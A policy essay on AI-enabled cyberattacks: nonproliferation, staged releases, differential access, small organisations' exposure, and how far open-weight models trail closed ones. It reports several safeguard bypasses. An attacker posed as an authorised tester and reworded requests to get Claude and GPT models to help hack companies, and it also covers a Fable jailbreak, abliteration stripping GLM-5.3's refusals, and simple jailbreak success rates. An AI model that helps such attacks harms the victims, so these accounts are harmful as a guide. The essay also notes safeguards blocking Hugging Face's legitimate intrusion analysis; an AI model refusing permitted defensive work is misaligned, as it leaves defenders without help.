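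Others have since proposed more specific plans. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the executive branch act as a clearing house that ranks flaws and shares guidelines, a role that a White House executive order of June 2026 begins to set out. It also recommends that Congress fund open-source developers, small businesses and operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities. But Humpal, Noyes and Valentine (2026), in *Resilience Without Capacity*, argue that the White House's new cyber strategy depends on capabilities that the government is cutting. If they are right, the main obstacle in the United States is a lack of government capacity rather than a lack of ideas or technology.

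Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) predicts that cyber defence will take years to catch up with AI threats. The gap between closed and open models in cyber tests has lately been only months, so no government will finish that work within one buffer. This weakens the idea that society can use the buffer to finish preparing. It weakens the case for resilience much less, because good backups, manual controls and tested recovery plans also help against later models. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly write that earlier improvements to software strengthened the internet regardless of where the risks arose.

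### Keeping the capability away from attackers

The rival remedy is nonproliferation, or preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading, as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. Toner's example comes from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They distinguish the danger from terrorists and criminals from the danger of a race between great powers. Their nonproliferation strategy addresses only the first danger and has three pillars.

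Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers, much as governments track the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories and perhaps build location checks into the chips. These controls are strongest at the frontier, where training still takes enormous numbers of chips. Toner replies that they weaken over time for any given capability, because reaching it takes fewer and fewer chips.

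Information security means protecting the trained parameters of dangerous models from thieves. Bernardi and colleagues note how easily this can fail, citing Meta's Llama model, which leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Better security would help, since stealing a frontier model removes the buffer entirely, but it would not stop developers from publishing comparable models.

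The third pillar is safeguards, technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an incident that shows how they can fail. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the working files of a man in Addis Ababa who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round these by rewording his requests. Uren argues that a legitimate test and a crime look the same without knowledge of the user's intent. Both models date from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their limits. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Uren thinks the same man could now carry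 out his attacks with one.

Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer, and focus on tightening security across public and private systems. He admits this will be "a heavy lift".

The journalist Derek Thompson makes a broader case for strong government action in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He admires Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, but asks what would follow if they were wrong. If AI begins to improve itself, he writes, it could rapidly develop capabilities that strain the economy, the law and government. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he also argues that the history of other technologies is a poor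 guide because AI's dangerous abilities emerge without its developers having planned or predicted them. Thompson says he can understand treating AI as an abnormal technology that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against selling products that are too dangerous. He concludes that AI is abnormal, though Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he is vague about the rules he has in mind.

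Thompson's point about emergence is a serious problem for Toner's argument too. If nobody can foresee a capability, the buffer begins only when a model already has it. Mythos is a fair example, since Lawfare, the legal and security publication, says its hacking ability emerged from training models as software engineers. But the Frontier Model Forum's figures suggest that the ability to find flaws was roughly on trend. The general direction seems to have been foreseeable, but the particular jumps much less so.

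In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. They think such interventions can be justified but need stronger reasons. They doubt that the benefits of nonproliferation would outweigh its harms. Controlling nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. To enforce a real ban, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones.

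They also fear that such powers, once granted, would keep growing, and they point to earlier attempts at restriction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed was narrower. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, on the grounds that it would help criminals hide, but later gave way, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The comparison is limited, because encryption let criminals conceal what they said, while a model like Mythos can do much of an attack for them. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a case in which people did accept wider powers, when terrorists' use of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI.

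Their most practical objection is that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single point of control. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected resilience in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nonproliferation has one advantage. A government can quickly impose limits on a handful of companies by executive action, while resilience requires action from thousands of organisations. The events of June 2026 show both this speed and a drawback. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a jailbreak in Fable, a way around its safeguards. The White House ordered export controls on Fable and Mythos covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so complex to comply with that it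 withdrew both products, so defenders lost them along with everyone else.

OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, reported that the government later revoked the controls. It argued that such limits "can only ever be a temporary solution" because other companies soon catch up.

Advocates and critics of nonproliferation are closer than their slogans suggest. Toner says that many advocates, when she presses them, turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which is near her own view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, do seem to want to prevent proliferation indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a delay is worth much if nobody uses it, and how far governments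 should go to extend it.

### Giving defenders the capability first

Differential access is meant to provide some of the benefits of both resilience and limits on access. Developers can provide it in three broad ways, with stricter approaches for more dangerous capabilities.

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest ones, such as those open models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight, so attackers can use it too |
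| Manage access | Medium or high risk | Vetted users, with more freedom for the most trusted | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Those that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few carefully chosen defenders | Most defenders go without |

To choose between them, a developer can score the model on a range of security skills, from no ability up to that of a well-resourced state, and go by the highest score. It then considers each group of defenders. Giving a group access is safer if its members can use the tool well and protect it from theft, and more valuable if many other people depend on them.

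Managed access usually sorts users into tiers. The makers of major operating systems might get a model with very few safeguards. Independent security researchers might get a version that will write a demonstration exploit for a flaw but won't plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary public version. A developer that denies access by default can still help outsiders, for example by running the model against a hospital's network at the hospital's request and reporting what it finds.

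Project Glasswing was close to the strictest approach. Just Security reports that Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 further organisations. The recipients included non-profit groups that work on open-source security. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Just Security also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Access was therefore hard to control even with only about 50 organisations, and each one added makes unauthorised access more likely.

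Restricting access too tightly harms security as well as convenience. If a hostile government builds or steals a comparable model, defenders who never had access to one will be the least prepared. Hugging Face had this problem on a small scale when safeguards stopped it from using Anthropic's models to analyse an intrusion.

The water utility gains little directly from any of these schemes. With one person looking after its computers, it probably couldn't use a frontier model safely, so a careful developer would put it in the lowest tier. It benefits indirectly if its software suppliers are in a higher tier and it installs their patches. Limited access is most useful when developers give it to companies whose work protects many others, but customers who patch slowly remain vulnerable.

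Countries face a similar problem. Chatham House warns that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee a government access to the newest models in a crisis. The June export controls, which covered every foreign national, support this warning. Chatham House recommends that middle powers coordinate with one another.

Differential access is hard to apply to open-weight models. Lawfare points out that a government that vets models partly on their safeguards may have to set a prohibitively high bar for open ones, because attackers can remove the safeguards after release. Managed access could then amount to a ban on open release above a certain capability, which Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.

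### Whether the newest model beats an older one

Some people think limiting access almost completely solves the problem, because defenders would always have a better model than attackers. Defenders could use, say, GPT-6 against attacks planned with GPT-5, so the spread of older models would hardly matter. Bernardi and colleagues write more cautiously that the offence-defence balance could improve if frontier systems find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them.

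The argument is sound if three conditions hold at once. Attackers must not have stolen the newest model or built their own equivalent. The newest model must find every flaw an older one would find. And the owners of vulnerable systems must act on the findings before the older model reaches attackers. Even perfect code would leave some attacks possible, because an intruder can get in with a stolen password.

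The weakest requirement is that owners act in time. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reviewed the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It concluded that the new models had made it faster to find flaws and increased the number found, but had not led to faster repair. In that case, the lead in finding flaws produced a longer list of known problems, which is only a partial gain.

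Much depends on the slowest step. Suppose, for illustration, that the buffer is five months and the maker of the document program needs one month to find and fix a flaw with the newest model. A utility that installs the patch two months later is safe, with two months to spare, from attackers who need an equally good model to find the flaw. An operator that updates its control room once a year could have the flaw for thirteen months, the last eight of them after attackers have caught up. Both would be at risk sooner if attackers could work out the flaw from the published patch.

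Attackers can also learn to do more with an older model over time, so its abilities on release day are a poor guide to what someone will do with it six months later. Uren reports that researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models that lag the frontier. Aspen Digital thinks open-weight models, together with the software built around them to plan and check their work, are approaching parity with closed ones.

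Toner herself cautions that defending with the newest model can work "to some extent in some cases", and that it makes more sense as one part of using the buffer than as a reason to restrict access indefinitely. In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she more bluntly called it quite naive to say that all will be well because AI helps defenders more, even if that proves true in the long term. A teenager can use a newly released model almost immediately, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to deal with very old code and complicated divisions between their office computers and operational technology.

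For cyber defence, she cared more about getting well-designed, ready-made tools to the people who run water treatment plants and power grids than about what the most advanced model could do. On that view, installing a tool built on last year's model at a thousand utilities may do more to meet the coverage test than giving this year's model to fifty technology companies.

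## The case that poorly defended organisations will be left exposed

Arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders usually assume that defenders will respond to worsening attacks by spending more and adopting better tools. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy of Harvard Law School and Twm Stone, an independent researcher, argue that most organisations don't do this. They have got by with weak security because few attackers had the time or skill to target them. If AI gives attackers both, attacks could multiply long before these organisations improve their security, however good the best defensive tools are.

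### Leading-edge and trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone sort organisations by how they handle risk. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, are willing to spend on defence and able to change their systems quickly. They often run networks that give nobody access by default, including their own staff, and some pay researchers to hunt for unknown flaws in other companies' software. They still suffer breaches, as Microsoft did at the hands of Chinese attackers in 2023, but they adjust to new threats. Trailing-edge organisations run old software, patch it slowly, and mostly don't adjust. Some want to improve but can't change fast enough, and others don't expect an attack.

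Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest little, extra investment on both sides tends to help the attacker, who will probably find some flaw that the defender missed. When both invest a lot, extra investment tends to help the defender, because a fixed system has a limited number of flaws and a thorough search can find nearly all of them. Murphy and Stone accept this, but a defender who doesn't invest never reaches the level at which more investment helps the defender.

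They take some of their evidence on current habits from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), based on interviews between August and December 2025, has newer figures.

| Measure | All businesses, 2025 edition | All businesses, 2025/26 edition | Medium businesses, 2025/26 | Large businesses, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
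| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 32% | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Staff training on cyber security in the past year | 19% | 19% | 54% | 84% |

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is becoming more common, but patching policies and training have barely changed. Large businesses do much better on all three measures, though about a quarter of them did not report a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

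Such figures are an imperfect guide to how safe a firm is. A small firm whose computers update themselves may be well protected without any written policy, and a firm with a policy may not follow it. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had a patching policy in March 2017, when the makers of Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in the tool. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application, because it relied on employees to remember which software each system ran. Attackers got in on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An internal audit had pointed out the weaknesses in Equifax's patching years earlier and the company hadn't fixed them, which shows that a poorly defended organisation can be large, rich and aware of its problem.

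### Why weak organisations have mostly escaped

Until recently, a serious attack needed a person at nearly every step, from choosing the target and adapting the exploit to finding a way through an unfamiliar network and sorting the stolen data. Murphy and Stone argue that there are far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because legitimate software jobs pay well. Police and intelligence agencies deter some would-be attackers by tracing attacks through human habits, such as reusing code or working at certain hours, and by sometimes arresting suspects who travel abroad.

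Research supports the idea that the effort required limits what attackers do. Because a new exploit costs a lot to develop before it earns anything, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers would exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer easy flaws and be slow to use new ones. Data on two million attack signatures matched these predictions. A utility with dozens of unpatched flaws may therefore have faced attacks on only a few of them.

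Small firms do get attacked. In the newer survey, 43% of UK businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, mostly phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. But small firms have largely escaped attackers who study their particular network. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a choice between breadth and depth. An attacker could send the same crude attack to millions of people or put great effort into one valuable target, but could almost never do both.

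Murphy and Stone think AI weakens each of the limits on attackers. An attacker can hand most of the work to a model and supervise many attacks at once. A novice can get coaching from a model in skills that used to take a degree or years of practice. Using a model also leaves investigators fewer of the attacker's personal habits to trace, although Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually. In August 2025, they assumed that models would keep improving and that criminals would get versions willing to help them. Both assumptions look more likely to hold since AISI's tests and the release of open-weight models only months behind the frontier.

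### The economics of the marginal attack

Criminals who want money will attack only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a small clinic has a 5% chance of taking $40,000, so it is worth $2,000 on average (0.05 × $40,000). If the attack costs $5,000 in skilled labour, it is not worth launching. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attacker makes an average profit of $1,500, and the clinic becomes a target even though its defences have not changed.

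The clinic could try to make itself unprofitable to attack again. When an attack cost $5,000, it needed a 12.5% chance of success to break even, well above the 5% chance it had against the clinic. At $500, it needs only 1.25%. The clinic would have to cut the chance of a successful attack more than fourfold, from 5% to below 1.25%.

Many organisations that would have been profitable to attack were spared because attackers lacked the labour to reach them. A gang with time for 20 attacks a year will pick the 20 most lucrative targets and ignore a clinic that would yield $1,500. Once AI models do the work, the gang can attack both the clinic and a bank.

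Attackers also have to choose their targets, and Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that they can't see in advance which victims will prove profitable. Suppose that one organisation in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that an attacker must succeed in one attack in 20 to avoid a loss. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the others (10,000 ÷ 20). Such signs are rare, so most vulnerable people escape harm. If each attack became ten times cheaper, one success in 200 would be enough, and the sign would only have to be 50 times more common. Murphy and Stone add that AI also makes the search easier. Existing tools can scan the whole IPv4 internet, the older and more crowded part of the address system, in a few minutes, and a model can work out which of the machines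 they find run vulnerable software.

The same reasoning applies to obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers concentrated on popular programs. Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues found that early-2025 models could already discover and exploit simple flaws in little-used software. This is worrying for infrastructure, some of which depends on embedded computers and niche web services that hardly anyone maintains, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026).

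*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also supports this argument for ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. In the model, AI assistance steeply increased successful attacks on small enterprises but only modestly increased those on large ones. For attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones. Because these are model outputs and not counts of real attacks, they mainly show that the economic argument is coherent when worked through in detail.

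Losing a sum that is modest to a criminal can ruin the victim. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) reports that 57% of small and medium-sized firms surveyed by ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, said a cybersecurity problem could well put them out of business.

States bent on sabotage do not follow the profit rule. A government that wants to cut off a rival's water doesn't care whether the utility could pay $40,000. Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues limit their model to attackers who want money, and say that states already had the resources they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, by the entrepreneur Steve Newman, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation. US agencies found it inside the networks of American ports, energy systems and water controls, apparently preparing to disrupt them. Newman thinks infrastructure has escaped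 routine failures more because such governments hold back than because its defences are good, which he calls a "cyberattack overhang". Cheaper attacks probably change little for a government that has already broken in. They may matter much more for small groups with political aims, which don't need a profit, have lacked the skill until now and may fear retaliation less.

### Why attackers adopt new tools faster

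Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner note that attackers can start using a new model much sooner than defenders. A defender has to find the money, persuade managers, test the tool on systems that nobody fully understands and get permission to change them. Murphy and Stone explain what causes these delays.

Some defensive tools spread easily. Programmers everywhere use the same few languages, so a tool that reviews code for one company will work for most others. Tools that monitor a network or track every machine on it are harder to spread, because each organisation has its own mix of equipment and someone has to fit the tool to it. Equifax spent two years on a plan to modernise its security before the 2017 attack and still missed several of the plan's main goals.

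Old equipment also slows improvements in security. One large manufacturer told the UK government's interviewers that its machines depended on old software that could not meet Cyber Essentials, the official standard for basic protection. Newman notes that regulation can make it hard to update medical devices.

Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues point out that if this makes one attempted exploit in ten fail, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. But if a defensive tool wrongly shuts down a utility's pump, it causes the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. The utility's managers therefore have good reason to test such a tool for months, while an attacker has no comparable reason to wait.

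Organisations that wait for an attack before they invest in security will probably have to compete for the same few specialists. Murphy and Stone report that companies tend to increase security spending sharply after a breach. That works tolerably well while breaches are rare. If attacks rise across the whole economy at once, Murphy and Stone expect a severe shortage of people to do the work, so spending will rise faster than protection improves.

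### Who pays when an organisation fails

Spending little on security can be reasonable from an organisation's own point of view. In the newer UK survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. The survey probably misses some of the rarest and costliest attacks, but a manager who looked only at these numbers would not hire a security team.

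Organisations deciding how much to spend on security leave out the losses an attack would cause other people, which economists call externalities. When ransomware hit the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, motorists across the American South rushed to buy petrol. Customers whose details are stolen from a company face the risk of identity theft.

A water utility shows how this leads to too little investment. Suppose, again for illustration, that it has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $500,000 in repairs and cost its customers $10 million in closed businesses, spoiled stock and emergency supplies. A security programme that costs $50,000 a year would halve that chance. It would save the utility an average of $5,000 a year, far less than the programme costs, but it would save customers an average of $100,000, so the town as a whole would benefit. The utility's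 managers may care about the town and buy the programme anyway, but they would have to justify the loss to whoever sets their budget.

The problem exists without AI, but AI makes it more expensive. If cheap attacks raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2% to 6%, the programme would save the utility $15,000 a year and its customers $300,000. The programme would then be worth three times as much to the town, but it would still look like a loss to the utility.

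To change organisations' financial incentives, Murphy and Stone would let people sue a company that lost their data after failing to take reasonable precautions, and would set a legal minimum standard for those precautions. They would have governments subsidise security audits for organisations without their own experts. They admit that lawsuits may do little to change small organisations, which may not know about the risk. A right to sue over stolen data would also not apply when an attack stops a utility's pumps. Both remedies are additional measures that a society relying only on the spread of frontier AI would not take.

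### Whether suppliers and AI can fill the gap

Small organisations don't have to defend themselves alone, and this is probably the best reply to Murphy and Stone. In the newer UK survey, 48% of businesses had an outside security provider, and the share was higher among small businesses (64%) and medium ones (70%). Some of these providers search their clients' systems for flaws and fix them. Newman gives an encouraging precedent. Worms such as Conficker spread widely across the internet but are now rare, and he thinks one of the main reasons is that computer makers and internet providers began to include firewalls, which block unwanted connections and made most users safer without any effort on their part.

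Murphy and Stone accept that trailing-edge organisations benefit when their suppliers improve, particularly if the organisations use cloud services. An accountant whose programs all run on a large company's servers may be quite well protected unless someone steals the accountant's password.

Suppliers help much less with equipment on the customer's premises. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix that operators of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But many industrial control systems and firewalls contained the same code. Their users had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and if the manufacturer had closed, the fix never came. Attackers still favour such equipment. One example is the VPN device, which lets staff connect from outside and which customers often have to update themselves. The consultancy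 S-RM found VPN devices in 68% of the cases it handled in which attackers exploited remote access, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

Others hope that AI will do the work of the security staff these organisations can't hire. Murphy and Stone think it could do a good deal of it. A system that automatically listed every machine would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application, and they expect that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. An outside provider could set up one AI system and use it for hundreds of clients, which would spread much of the cost that Murphy and Stone worry about.

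But the obstacle is often getting vulnerabilities fixed rather than finding them. In early 2024, Newman cited a report from CISA, the US cyber security agency, which sometimes needed subpoenas to learn who owned a vulnerable infrastructure system. Owners did not fix most of the problems within the year CISA found them. An AI tool that also makes repairs needs the authority to change important systems, which creates a new risk. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which an organisation with weak controls can find it worthwhile to use less AI as the AI becomes more capable, because the danger of giving it authority grows faster than the benefit. A utility with one computer technician is close to that situation, and might reasonably let a model list problems but not change the control systems.

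### The criminals' own bottlenecks

Murphy and Stone's argument is strongest if skilled labour was the main thing holding criminals back. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats it as the main constraint and describes that constraint as already disappearing. Herley put more weight on the later stage of turning access into money. A thief with a stolen bank password can move funds, but the bank can usually reverse the transfer. He therefore needs a "money mule", who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the number of mules limits the thief's income far more than the number of passwords does. A model that stole ten times as many passwords would therefore not make him ten times richer.

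Ransomware gangs can make money more easily, because victims pay them directly and other criminals sell ready-made tools for running the extortion. Even so, more attacks have not brought in proportionately more money. *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, published by The Record, cites figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, but payments came to about $820 million, close to the initial count for 2024, and only 28% of victims paid. Among S-RM's own clients, however, the share who paid rose from 14% to 24%, so the decline may not be general. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports that the price of access to a hacked organisation fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Perhaps criminals can now break into more organisations than they can profit from.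 The lower price also makes further attacks cheaper.

The illustrative $500 attack on the clinic would remain profitable unless collecting and laundering the $40,000 cost more than three-quarters of that sum. Costs that high are possible for some kinds of fraud but look unlikely for extortion.

Criminals' discussions suggest that AI has done little for this stage so far. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides activity on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages of fraud. The two in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 events involving AI out of more than 1,000. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which studied data from criminal communities, found AI in simple, large-scale schemes such as click fraud, but no widespread disruption of the market for technical skill. It also found that novices valued the company of other hackers as much as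 the instruction. These findings are evidence against the claim that AI had already removed the labour limit. They are weaker evidence about the present, because the second study came out in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and forum posts may not show what the most capable gangs do in private.

AI could also ease the bottleneck itself. Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues gave models half a million emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The best model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. Models could also find secrets suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair, without human help. Processing the emails cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, against $1.50 with the conventional tool, so in 2025 the method was not always profitable. But prices have been falling quickly,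 and a gang that can find the most damaging document in each victim's files may persuade more victims to pay.

Criminals may attack less often when it is hard to collect money, but that does not reduce the damage when they do attack. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which US prosecutors attributed to North Korea, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed a patch released two months earlier, and it disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The attackers received only about $250,000 in ransom, but the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses.

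## How long capabilities take to spread, and how long defenders take to prepare

The organisations that WannaCry hit in 2017 had two months to install the patch that would have protected them. With AI, defenders' warning time is roughly the time that open-weight models take to match the strongest closed ones, which most estimates put at four to seven months for security skills. That is enough for a company that updates its computers every week to do a great deal, but too short for an organisation that needs a year to agree a budget. A water utility that replaces its control equipment over five years will finish long after attackers have the same capabilities.

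### How far open-weight models trail

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators give both the same tests. They find the older closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between their release dates. AISI did this in July 2026 with 70 short security tasks, ranging from some that suit a person with a technical background but little security knowledge to eight that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

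The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, so it lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

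AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened. But the February models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat that jump as quickly. When the frontier is moving fast, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

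The research organisation Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the average at three months. Converting scores into months is imprecise, however. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model of April 2026, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the top is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

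Two other estimates cover security alone. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) used a security version of Epoch AI's index and put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
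|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research | 291 security tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Index of security skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

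Anthropic's researchers see a shorter lag for GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced it. On ExploitBench, a public test that uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026).

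If Lee and Barry's lag runs from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be right, because GLM-5.3 may be unusually strong at exploits and weaker at other security work. Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in portraying a rival's freely available model as dangerous, although anyone can repeat the test with GLM-5.3.

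By November the gap between restricted and open-weight models was modest in some tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a trial in which the evaluation company Vals asked models to break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

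### What can shorten the lag

Attackers need not wait for an open-weight model if they can pay for a closed one and get round its safeguards, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did. Once a company sells access to a new model, only the safeguards delay its misuse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the result is weak evidence about more skilled attempts. AISI and CAISI found much the same weakness in Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without resistance.

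Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights with a known technique called abliteration, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Stronger safety training by Z.ai would therefore have given defenders little extra time once the weights were public.

A government that stole a closed frontier model's weights would have good reason to keep them to itself. If it did, ransomware gangs would still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, but the government's targets would have no delay in which to prepare.

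Frontier capabilities reach home computers last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Most criminals can rent larger machines in the meantime, so this extra delay probably protects few people.

### What staged releases have bought

A developer can hold a dangerous model back, but the protection ends when someone else publishes an equivalent. The delay is therefore the shorter of two periods:

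delay gained = the shorter of (time the developer withholds the model, time until an equivalent is freely available)

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's members in April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If the two models are comparable, the restriction gave defenders a head start of between four and five months, during which Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws. If Lee and Barry are right that GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos Preview, the head start had not yet ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

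Anthropic can't take credit for all of that delay, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it completed The Last Ones as often as Mythos Preview's April version did. It was weaker at exploits, scoring 40.7 on ExploitBench against 57.2 in the figures Mediafax reproduces. Even so, a model with some of the same abilities was on general sale within weeks, and OpenAI's safeguards kept attackers from using it freely.

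Z.ai staged its own release on a much smaller scale. On 14 August it announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls and let selected security partners use the model in controlled conditions. Two weeks is enough time for the bank in the earlier example, which patches within a week, to act on a partner's warning, but the water utility would still be six weeks from its next planned maintenance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, contrasts this temporary limit with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of writing exploits, and neither has set an end date for this requirement.

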